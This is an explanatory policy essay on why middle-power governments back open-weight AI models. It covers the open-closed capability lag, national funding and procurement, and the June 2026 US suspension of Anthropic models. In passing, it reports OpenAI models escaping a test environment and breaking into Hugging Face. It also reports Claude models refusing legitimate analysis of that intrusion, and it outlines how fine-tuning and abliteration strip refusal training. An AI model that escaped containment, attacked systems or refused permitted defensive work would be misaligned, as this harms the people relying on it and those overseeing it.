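# Why middle-power governments tend to favour open-weight AI models

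## Middle powers, open-weight models and who makes them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most governments outside the United States and China do not restrict the publication of such models, and many fund, buy or build on them. Few of these countries have a lead in AI that open release would give away. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. Why do governments that lead in neither models nor chips tend to support the free release of model weights?

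### What a downloaded model allows

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns a user's text into a reply. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model from July 2025, has 235 billion of these numbers, according to Epoch AI. If the developer keeps the file, the model is closed and customers have only API access, which means they send requests to servers that the developer or a partner runs. That access can end, as foreign users of American models found in June 2026.

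A user who has the file can do much more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists benefits including hosting the model privately without sending data to the developer, adapting it to particular tasks, and having a stable base that no provider can alter or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights. Researchers who have them can follow the model's internal calculations as it works, although nobody can read the numbers the way a programmer reads code.

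The work behind CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a plain example of self-hosting. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK institute. Its staff downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, put it on cloud servers under their own control and ran every test without sending one request to Z.ai, the developer. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same comparison they had to use an API. A model of GLM-5.2's size needs data-centre processors. Smaller ones run on a single good graphics card with no network connection, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, has an August 2025 estimate that models of that size catch up with the frontier within a year. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time.)

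Modifying a model can matter in ways that its developers do not plan for. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary that argues for open models, describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first used closed Claude models to analyse the intrusion, but these refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between studying an attack and launching one. The staff then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2 that the American chipmaker Nvidia had compressed to run faster.

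### Why a release is permanent

Developers cannot take back weights they have released. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* describes how copies move to mirror sites, torrents and peer-to-peer networks. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for all its customers at once, since they all use the same servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and cannot make anyone install it. Users have a stable base for the same reason, because the developer cannot change the copies they already hold.

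Safeguards are also easier to remove once a model's weights are released. Many of a closed model's safeguards are outside the weights, on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, monitor for misuse and suspend accounts. Someone who runs the weights elsewhere runs them without these protections. The safeguards inside the model remain, mainly refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. But users who have the weights can change them, and a little further training can undo the refusal training. So can "abliteration", an edit to the weights that suppresses the internal signal behind refusals.

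None of this takes much money or skill. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimated that stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Hugging Face hosts thousands of abliterated models, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. It adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident during fine-tuning (short further training on selected examples) and that standard tests can miss the damage. Because safeguards can be removed or weakened, CAISI treats its results on how GLM-5.2 responds to manipulative prompts as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Researchers are trying to build weights that resist tampering, but the work is at an early stage, and AISI states that no current approach guarantees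 safety.

### Open-weight and open-source

Politicians and companies often call open-weight models "open-source", which is usually wrong. An open-source model, as Brookings uses the term, comes with the code that produced its weights and information about its training data, so that others could in principle check or repeat the work. An open-weight model comes with the weights and perhaps little else. Z.ai advertises GLM-5.2 as the strongest "open-source" model for coding, while CAISI classes it as open-weight.

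This difference matters for policy because the best-known argument for open-source software is that many readers find and fix its flaws. The Centre for Future Generations argues that this doesn't apply to weights, because outsiders can remove a model's protections but can't check the weights for flaws by reading them. Brookings argues that open models are easier for outsiders to evaluate and can be a foundation for more secure systems. These claims can both be true. Being able to download GLM-5.2 helped CAISI test it, but the tests measured the model's behaviour and did not identify a faulty line that someone could then repair.

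Open-weight models can also come with legal conditions. Epoch AI classifies DeepSeek-V3.2's licence as unrestricted and that of Google's Gemma 4 as restricted. Such conditions are hard to enforce once the weights are released. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but users allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

### Which states count as middle powers

The London institute Chatham House, in a paper on AI sovereignty, describes middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. The boundary is disputed, mostly at the lower end. Nearly any government can say it aims to influence AI, and the paper's interviews and workshops included Thailand and Vietnam as well as France and the UK. A narrower definition, which is more useful for comparing policies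 on model release, also requires substantial economic and technical strength. By that definition, the main middle powers are the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland. The EU also counts when it acts as a bloc, for instance when it legislates.

These are unlike countries. Some are home to developers of large models and some have hardly any. They face the same market, though.

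### The model market in late 2026

The strongest models are closed and American. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

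The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared releases on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, scored 323. France's Mistral also publishes weights, but the Centre for Future Generations put its models 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems.

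American models tend to be closed and Chinese ones open, with exceptions on both sides. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights, did the same with its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

### How far open-weight models lag

How much a government gives up by relying on open-weight models depends largely on the lag, the time since closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. Recent estimates range from about three to eight months.

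| Estimate | Date | Subject of the tests | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Average of the leaders | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
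| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months (93 days) |

Epoch AI's four-month gap is an average on its Capabilities Index. That gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are rough. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but Epoch AI's error ranges for the two overlap. A one-month difference between two such estimates therefore means little.

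CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI fits these values to all its results at once, with equal weight for each subject area, and puts the capabilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly fourteen times the odds of solving the same task. The lag is the time between the releases of comparable models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

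AISI tests only cyber skills, and in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

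The estimates differ largely because testers use different benchmarks. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, five months behind on AISI's short tasks and eight on CAISI's suite. On a public mathematics benchmark it scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100%, but on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can choose to report the tests on which their models do well. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and has published its method, which reduces the concern that an American agency measuring how far China is behind America might overstate the gap. For work unlike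 anything in the public tests, the longer estimates are probably the better guide.

Timing explains some of the rest. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grew to 93 days by 3 December only because no better open-weight model had come out. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so every estimate here is of the lag behind the best publicly available models.

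It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months was down from the 6 to 10 it had measured through most of 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, averaged 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Barry's later estimate of 6 to 7 months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses different tests, so it cannot show that the gap has widened again.

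### Whose open models people use

Chinese models also lead in use. The Centre for Future Generations says DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series dominate open-weight adoption worldwide. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used even in the United States, after a seven-month investigation that drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committee wants an American alternative and has reason to stress the problem, but it says the models are widely used because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

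Exact shares by country of origin are hard to determine. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without saying where it came from, and the committee concedes that much of the use is hard to track. Download counts are a poor substitute because they count a student's experiment and a bank's customer-service system as one download each, and they miss copies shared afterwards.

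The price advantage of open models depends on the comparison. Using developers' advertised prices and only tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Users who pay another company to host the open models may face different prices. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark. The terms of use can also change. New Chinese licences require some big companies to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer, and the House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign use of the best Chinese models.

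## What middle-power governments have done

A government can favour open-weight models by leaving their publication legal, paying for models on condition that the developers publish them, running open-weight models in its own departments, or supporting openness in diplomacy. These show very different levels of commitment. A government that pays for a model and then gives it away has clearly made a choice, whereas leaving publication legal requires no action and may only mean that ministers have not yet considered the subject.

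### Leaving publication legal

The EU has come closest to writing a preference for openness into law. Its AI Act, which France and Germany apply, sets lighter transparency duties for free and open-source models. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) lists the Act among the EU laws that already support open source. Japan's AI Promotion Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and India's AI governance guidelines do not ban publishing model weights either.

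Canada and the UK have no general AI law that could restrict a release. Canada's first attempt at one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026). The British government wants to be a world leader in regulating advanced AI but is struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, Breese reported in October in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). British law is therefore weak evidence of what ministers want, and they may yet decide to regulate open releases.

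### Paying for open models

Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, listed seven governments that were directly backing the development of language models and had published them openly or intended to: Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The models included Japan's Fugaku-LLM, the UAE's Falcon models and Singapore's SEA-LION, on which the Singaporean government planned to spend about $52 million. Switzerland has since released Apertus, which Chatham House describes as a fully open public model that outsiders can audit and that people can use without relying on foreign companies. *Beyond Open Source* (2026), by Open Future, a European group that campaigns for shared digital resources, also lists Germany's SOOFI and Poland's PLLuM as open models with national support.

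The same list includes the French company Mistral. The French government supported its fundraising in 2023, according to Chavez, but such support does not oblige a company to publish anything. South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025. Its chief AI strategist wanted the country to control every layer of the technology, which a country can do with either closed or open models.

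### Using open models in government

The UK has the clearest record of backing open AI. Its in-house AI team, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, brings in university experts to build open-source tools for services from education to policing, according to the UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026). The law firm CMS says the experts will build systems that analyse images and video to help councils decide which roads to repair first, and tools that defence and security teams can use without a network connection. Departments can run, inspect and adapt the models themselves. Meta contributed $1 million to the programme.

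The European Commission has also paid for the development of open models for cities and governments, and is developing others for work on natural disasters, farming and health. The French and German programmes that the Commission singles out, La Suite and openDesk, provide collaborative tools for civil servants. They are good evidence that these governments like open software, but little evidence of their views on language models.

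### Backing openness in diplomacy

The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding document in Paris on 29 May that sets out a common vocabulary for AI openness. The ministers credit open-weight models with good value for money, easier adaptation to particular sectors and more "strategic digital autonomy". They also acknowledge that openness raises concerns about misuse, security flaws and supply chains, but leave the study of those risks to future work.

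The terms for open models describe four levels of openness. The most open is open-source AI with open data, where the developer publishes the weights, the code and all the training data. At the second level, the developer may describe rather than publish training data that it cannot legally or technically share. "Open weights" means the developer publishes the weights and the code needed to run them, under a licence without restrictions. "Weights available" means the developer publishes the same files under a licence that limits commercial use, or where or for what purposes the model can be used. In everyday usage and most policy, "open-weight models" covers both of these last two levels.

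Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the UK all adopted the text. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists it among the meeting's documents. The EU will promote European open-source tools, including AI, in partner countries under its own diplomatic programme.

### The comparison

Plain entries in the table are based on laws and official documents. Those in italics rely on outside analysts and journalists, in some cases from 2024. A question mark means that evidence is missing, so the government may still have acted.

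| Government | Leaves publication legal | Pays for open models | Uses open models itself | Backs openness in diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, with lighter duties | Yes | Yes, procures them for cities and governments | Yes, promotes open tools abroad |
| UK | *Yes, but future rules undecided* | Partly, computing time for open tools | Yes, builds tools in house | Yes, through the G7 |
| Canada | *Yes, no general AI law* | Promised, with no sum | ? | Yes, through the G7 and a planned effort of its own |
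| France | Yes, under EU law | *Supports Mistral* | Open office software, models unclear | Yes, through the G7 |
| Germany | Yes, under EU law | *Yes, SOOFI* | Open office software, models unclear | Yes, through the G7 |
| Japan | Yes | *Yes, Fugaku-LLM* | ? | Yes, through the G7 |
| South Korea | Yes | *Large AI fund, openness unclear* | ? | ? |
| India | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Singapore | ? | *Yes, SEA-LION* | ? | *Yes, invites foreign partners* |
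| UAE | ? | *Yes, Falcon* | ? | *Yes, a $300 million foundation* |
| Switzerland | ? | *Yes, Apertus* | ? | ? |

The pattern is strongest in funding and diplomacy and weakest in government use, where only the EU and the UK have a clear record. This gap matters because a government shows more confidence in open models by relying on them for its own work than by praising them at a summit.

### The EU Open Source Strategy

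The Commission published its strategy on 3 June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty, with proposals for a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), President Ursula von der Leyen justified the package by saying that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind its hospitals, energy grids and services.

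The €2 billion for open source in the EU's technological sovereignty package is an estimate of what the public and private sectors will together need to raise over seven years. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of the package's large figures are targets of this kind. The package also includes €120 billion for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centres. Spread evenly, €2 billion is about €286 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the €264 billion the EU spends annually on IT products and services, most of them American and proprietary. The current EU budget has provided €800 million for open source, but the Commission admits that this funding lacked a focus on sustaining projects in the long term.

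Very little of the strategy is about AI models. The Commission defines open source as software under a licence that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires available source code and forbids discrimination against any field of use. Weights are not source code, and many open-weight licences restrict use, so much of the open-weight market falls outside this definition. The Commission is inconsistent about this, since the same document presents Mistral's open-weight models as a European success, and the Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* praises open weights for giving developers more transparency and control.

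The strategy covers models only briefly. They appear in one of seven entries in a list of technologies that could use more open-source work, alongside operating systems and chip design. The Commission wants to develop open-source models "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", but doesn't define those safeguards. It argues that openness helps security because anyone can inspect published source code for flaws. That works for an operating system but, as the Centre for Future Generations objects, not for weights.

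The EU's money for open models comes from programmes that were already running. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission* (2026), the EU has allocated €50 million to open models through its research programme, Horizon Europe. It is also paying €20 million of the €38 million cost of OpenEuroLLM, a family of models for all 24 official EU languages. Two further projects, ELLIOT (€25 million) and DVPS (€29 million), are building open models that handle images and sensor data as well as text. Some of these sums may overlap, so they total at most €124 million, about a quarter of the roughly €500 million that has gone into RISC-V, an open standard for processor design.

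These projects set a high standard of openness. OpenEuroLLM's developers are to publish the training data, training process and evaluation methods as well as the weights, which would put the models at or near the top of the G7 scale. Few developers of the leading Chinese or American open-weight models publish nearly as much.

The strategy also uses procurement. The Commission complains that public tenders tend to describe the features of proprietary products, which shuts out small open-source companies. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would promote open-source components in public purchasing. But the only firm target for usage, at least 30 million active users by 2030, is for office tools, messaging and email. For AI, the Commission will only track how many of its funding calls and projects include open models.

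Open Future supports the procurement plans but thinks the focus on code is a mistake for AI in particular. Developers need data as much as code, and European open-source developers have less data than their proprietary rivals. Open Future argues that without a common European supply of data, the EU could have capable open models that depend on data outside its control. If that is right, a policy meant to reduce dependence would only shift it to data.

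### Canada's "AI for All"

Canada published its strategy a day after the EU published its own. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) argues that the AI market is consolidating around a few proprietary systems, which leaves other countries dependent, locked in to particular suppliers and less able to adapt the technology to local needs. It presents open-source AI as the alternative, citing cost, adaptability and private hosting.

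Under its strategy, Canada will lead an international effort to invest in and sustain open-source AI. It will also help Canadian researchers, small companies and non-profits adopt open-source AI through an inventory and a shared library of tools. This part of the strategy does not list federal departments among the adopters.

Canada's AI strategy does not attach a sum to either action, though Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the whole strategy at more than C$2 billion. It does set aside C$700 million for computing power for small companies, C$500 million to help regional businesses take up AI, and another C$500 million for a fund that can buy stakes in promising AI firms. Jaxson Khan, a consultant interviewed in Hemmadi's *Canada joins the movement to make AI more open source* (2026), wanted more detail on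 what the government is trying to achieve with open source. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) counts the commitment to open source among the strategy's right choices, though he criticises the government for putting off hard decisions elsewhere.

In the section on Canadian models, by contrast, the government describes foundation models (general models that others adapt for many tasks) as strategic assets and warns that reliance on foreign ones could give other states leverage. It plans to keep Canada's model developers in the country and help them export. The main one is Cohere, which sells to companies and governments. The government promises to be a major customer for Canadian technology firms without asking for open release in return. This is somewhat at odds with its aim that Canadian exports offer an alternative to "closed, monopolized" systems.

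Canadian policy probably best fits Khan's description of the options, in which Canada can support companies like Cohere, negotiate continued access to American frontier models, and develop open-source AI as a third way to secure its position. Marc Etienne Ouimette, another consultant in Hemmadi's article, calls joint open-source investment a "hedge". A hedge is worth having even if the government expects to rely mostly on other options, which would explain why open source gets a page of strong argument but no budget.

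The Canadian government also promises a larger role for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in evaluating models, in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026).

### How strong the preference is

Germany, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the UAE and the EU have backed models that anyone can download. Canada has so far promoted openness mostly in words. India and South Korea clearly tolerate open release, but the evidence here does not show that they promote it.

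The UK is somewhere in between. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in June 2026 that Britain "has always chosen to open up new technologies", and announced a fund offering open-source developers 160,000 hours of processor time, worth a little over £500,000. That is about what 18 AI chips provide in a year, enough to turn a prototype into a working public tool but far too little to train a competitive model. The government may be sincere about open source, but the fund is a small part of its AI spending. Its wider AI sovereignty plan is worth £1.1 billion, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. Its Sovereign AI Unit, which the OECD describes as a new kind of government fund, can invest in computing, data, applications and frontier models.

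Several of these governments also deal with closed American laboratories, the UAE most extensively. It funds the open Falcon models and has launched a $300 million foundation to spread them. Abu Dhabi will also host a one-gigawatt data centre cluster, the first foreign site of OpenAI's Stargate project. Chatham House presents this as picking the American side in return for investment. Hosting the servers does not by itself give the UAE the weights of the models that run on them, which it does have for Falcon.

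The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, criticises partnerships that provide access to foreign technology without building British capacity. It recommends that the UK insist on knowledge transfer and joint development, and that it link support for open-source models to public computing power and adoption by institutions. Ministers who sign these deals and their critics can both favour open models, but they disagree about how much a country should rely on closed ones.

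The models that governments fund are not always strictly open, partly because many are built on another developer's model. Singapore's team based the second version of SEA-LION on Meta's Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2. Some of Sweden's models and all of Taiwan's TAIDE models also started from Llama. Meta's licence restricts use, and a government that adapts a restricted model takes on the original developer's conditions. On the G7 scale, these models have "weights available" rather than open weights. The EU's definition of open source would exclude them. The OpenEuroLLM project avoids the problem by publishing everything.

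### The United States and China

The preference extends beyond middle powers. In July 2025, the American government's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open models, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan supported international open-source cooperation. The United States also adopted the G7 text on openness (Digital Policy Alert, *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness*, 2026). The European Commission observes in its strategy that both countries shape the world's open-source projects, and that China does so in an increasingly strategic way.

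Like most middle powers, both superpowers approve of open models, but they can also restrict access to AI. In June 2026 the American government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds and OpenAI held back its latest release, according to ENS-PSL's *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). Beijing has reportedly considered limits of its own. Washington and Beijing have leading models to protect and can treat openness as one tool among several. Most middle powers have no such lead to lose, which is probably what sets them apart from the superpowers.

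### What an explanation has to fit

Middle-power governments have been paying for open models since at least 2023. The EU and Canada published their strategies on 3 and 4 June 2026, and the suspension of Anthropic's models came within days of the EU's announcement. Being cut off by America may have strengthened these governments' commitment to open models, but it cannot have started it. Fear of being cut off may have been an earlier motive. Chavez found in 2024 that Japan's Fugaku project aimed to produce models that do not rely on foreign technology, and that Australia's national science agency was already worried about foreign models becoming inaccessible or changing abruptly.

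The desire for models that work in local languages explains some governments' support for open-weight models much better than others'. SEA-LION supports 11 Southeast Asian languages, and OpenEuroLLM will cover all official EU languages. But the UAE trained Falcon mainly on English text, so a better Arabic model was not its main goal. Chavez suggests that the UAE wanted influence abroad, because foreign companies and governments can adapt a free model and come to depend on its makers.

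The EU has some of the most extensive AI rules in the world, and used them to give open models lighter duties. This is evidence against the view that governments allow open release only because they lack the capacity to regulate it. That explanation fits the UK better, since its ministers have not yet agreed on their rules.

Canada's and the UAE's support for open models is hard to explain by principle alone. Both governments advocate or fund open models, but Canada also wants its companies to sell models abroad, and the UAE wants OpenAI's data centres. A convincing explanation has to show why governments that are content to use closed models, and in Canada's case to promote a company that sells them, still want open ones to exist.

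## Protection against losing access to American models

A government that is happy to use closed American models may still want open ones as insurance, because the American government can cut off foreigners' access to the closed ones. This danger was hypothetical until June 2026, when an American order cut off nearly all users of Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days.

### The June 2026 directive

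Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the US government sent the company an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

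The order was probably the first export control on specific AI models rather than on the chips that run them, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, though it has an interest in playing the problem down. But even if the order was justified, foreign governments had reason to worry because it came without warning and made no exception for allies.

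David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, soon signalled that the block might be short, writing that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on general release (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, which *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026) described as "trusted" firms. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

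By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to give the government broader early access to future models and their safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two sides had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

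The direct damage was probably small, and governments reacted mainly to the precedent. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short for many organisations to come to depend on it, and foreign users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

### What governments said and did

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called for diversification. He told reporters on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

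Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the G7 summit in Evian that week, welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked the Americans not to keep the best AI to themselves, and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that he also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI that might shut off at any moment.

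The European Commission mostly asked for access. In its first response, it accepted that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, then described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Later in June, she raised the ban with the Trump administration. Two weeks after presenting the EU's sovereignty package, Ursula von der Leyen told the G7 that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models.

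The British politicians quoted in Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, drew different lessons. The MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised the UK for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security. According to a disputed account in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, Downing Street asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

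Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, warned the House of Lords on 16 June that Washington would restrict access to American models again and that Britain should not rely on Chinese open-source models either, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He proposed that the institute lead the training of a British model, at a cost of millions of pounds rather than billions. The minister promised only to look into it and pointed to £1.6 billion of existing commitments, with £500 million for investment in British AI firms and £1.1 billion for AI hardware. In July a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim" and asked for an overall plan for sovereignty, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

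Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that India's government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

The new promises in these responses were about domestic industry, infrastructure and renewed access to American models. None was a new measure on open weights. The EU and Canada had published their open-source strategies before the order. Britain's fund for open-source developers also dates from June, but it is small. Governments may have acted on open weights later, or without announcing it. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported growing interest in open models in July, especially Chinese ones.

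These reactions suggest that fear of a cut-off makes governments want sovereign AI in general, and that open weights are only one way to get it. European leaders responded by calling for the continent's own frontier models, according to Semafor. Such a model would protect Europe whether it was open or closed, if it ran on European servers. The advantage of open weights is that they already exist and are free to download.

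### How a fallback works

Downloaded weights are of little use in an emergency unless a government has prepared to run them. It first needs to store copies on machines it controls, along with the licence and the software that runs the model, because it cannot count on downloading them later from Hugging Face, another American company. It then needs servers with enough memory and processing power, either its own or a domestic provider's.

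Preparing the software and the staff takes the longest. An office application built on Claude sends requests in Anthropic's format and contains instructions that programmers have tuned for Claude, which may work badly with another model. Staff therefore have to adapt each application to the fallback model and test it in advance, then test again whenever the application or the model changes. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends purchasing rules that require AI systems to work with several suppliers. It also recommends reserved funds and agreements with alternative suppliers so that a government can switch quickly.

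When a government loses access to an American model, its administrators redirect requests from the American API to an open-weight model on the government's own servers. That model takes over the work it can do, perhaps more slowly or with more errors. Harder work stops or goes back to people.

Switching to another American company's API would be easier than switching to an open-weight model, and the replacement would usually be better. But the US government could cut off that API too, as the restriction on GPT-5.6 shows.

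### What a fallback is worth

A simple sum shows when this preparation pays off. The expected value of a fallback per year is

*V = p × d × L × s*

where *p* is the chance of a cut-off in any one year, *d* its length in days, *L* the daily loss without a fallback and *s* the share of that loss that the fallback prevents. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, with a daily loss of €5 million throughout.

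| Illustrative case | Chance per year | Days covered | Share of loss prevented | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut-off | 10% | 18 | 70% | €6.3 million |
| Short cut-off, ten days to switch over | 10% | 8 | 70% | €2.8 million |
| Short cut-off, older closed models still available | 10% | 18 | 10% | €0.9 million |
| Year-long cut-off | 2% | 365 | 70% | €25.6 million |
| Year-long cut-off, fallback ageing | 2% | 365 | 50% on average | €18.3 million |

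The year-long cut-off is a fifth as likely as the short one but lasts about twenty times as long, so protection against it is worth about four times as much. Most of a fallback's value therefore comes from protecting against rare, long cut-offs. Delays in switching to the fallback also matter less in a long cut-off. A government that needs ten days to switch loses more than half the benefit if access returns after 18 days, but less than 3% if the cut-off lasts a year.

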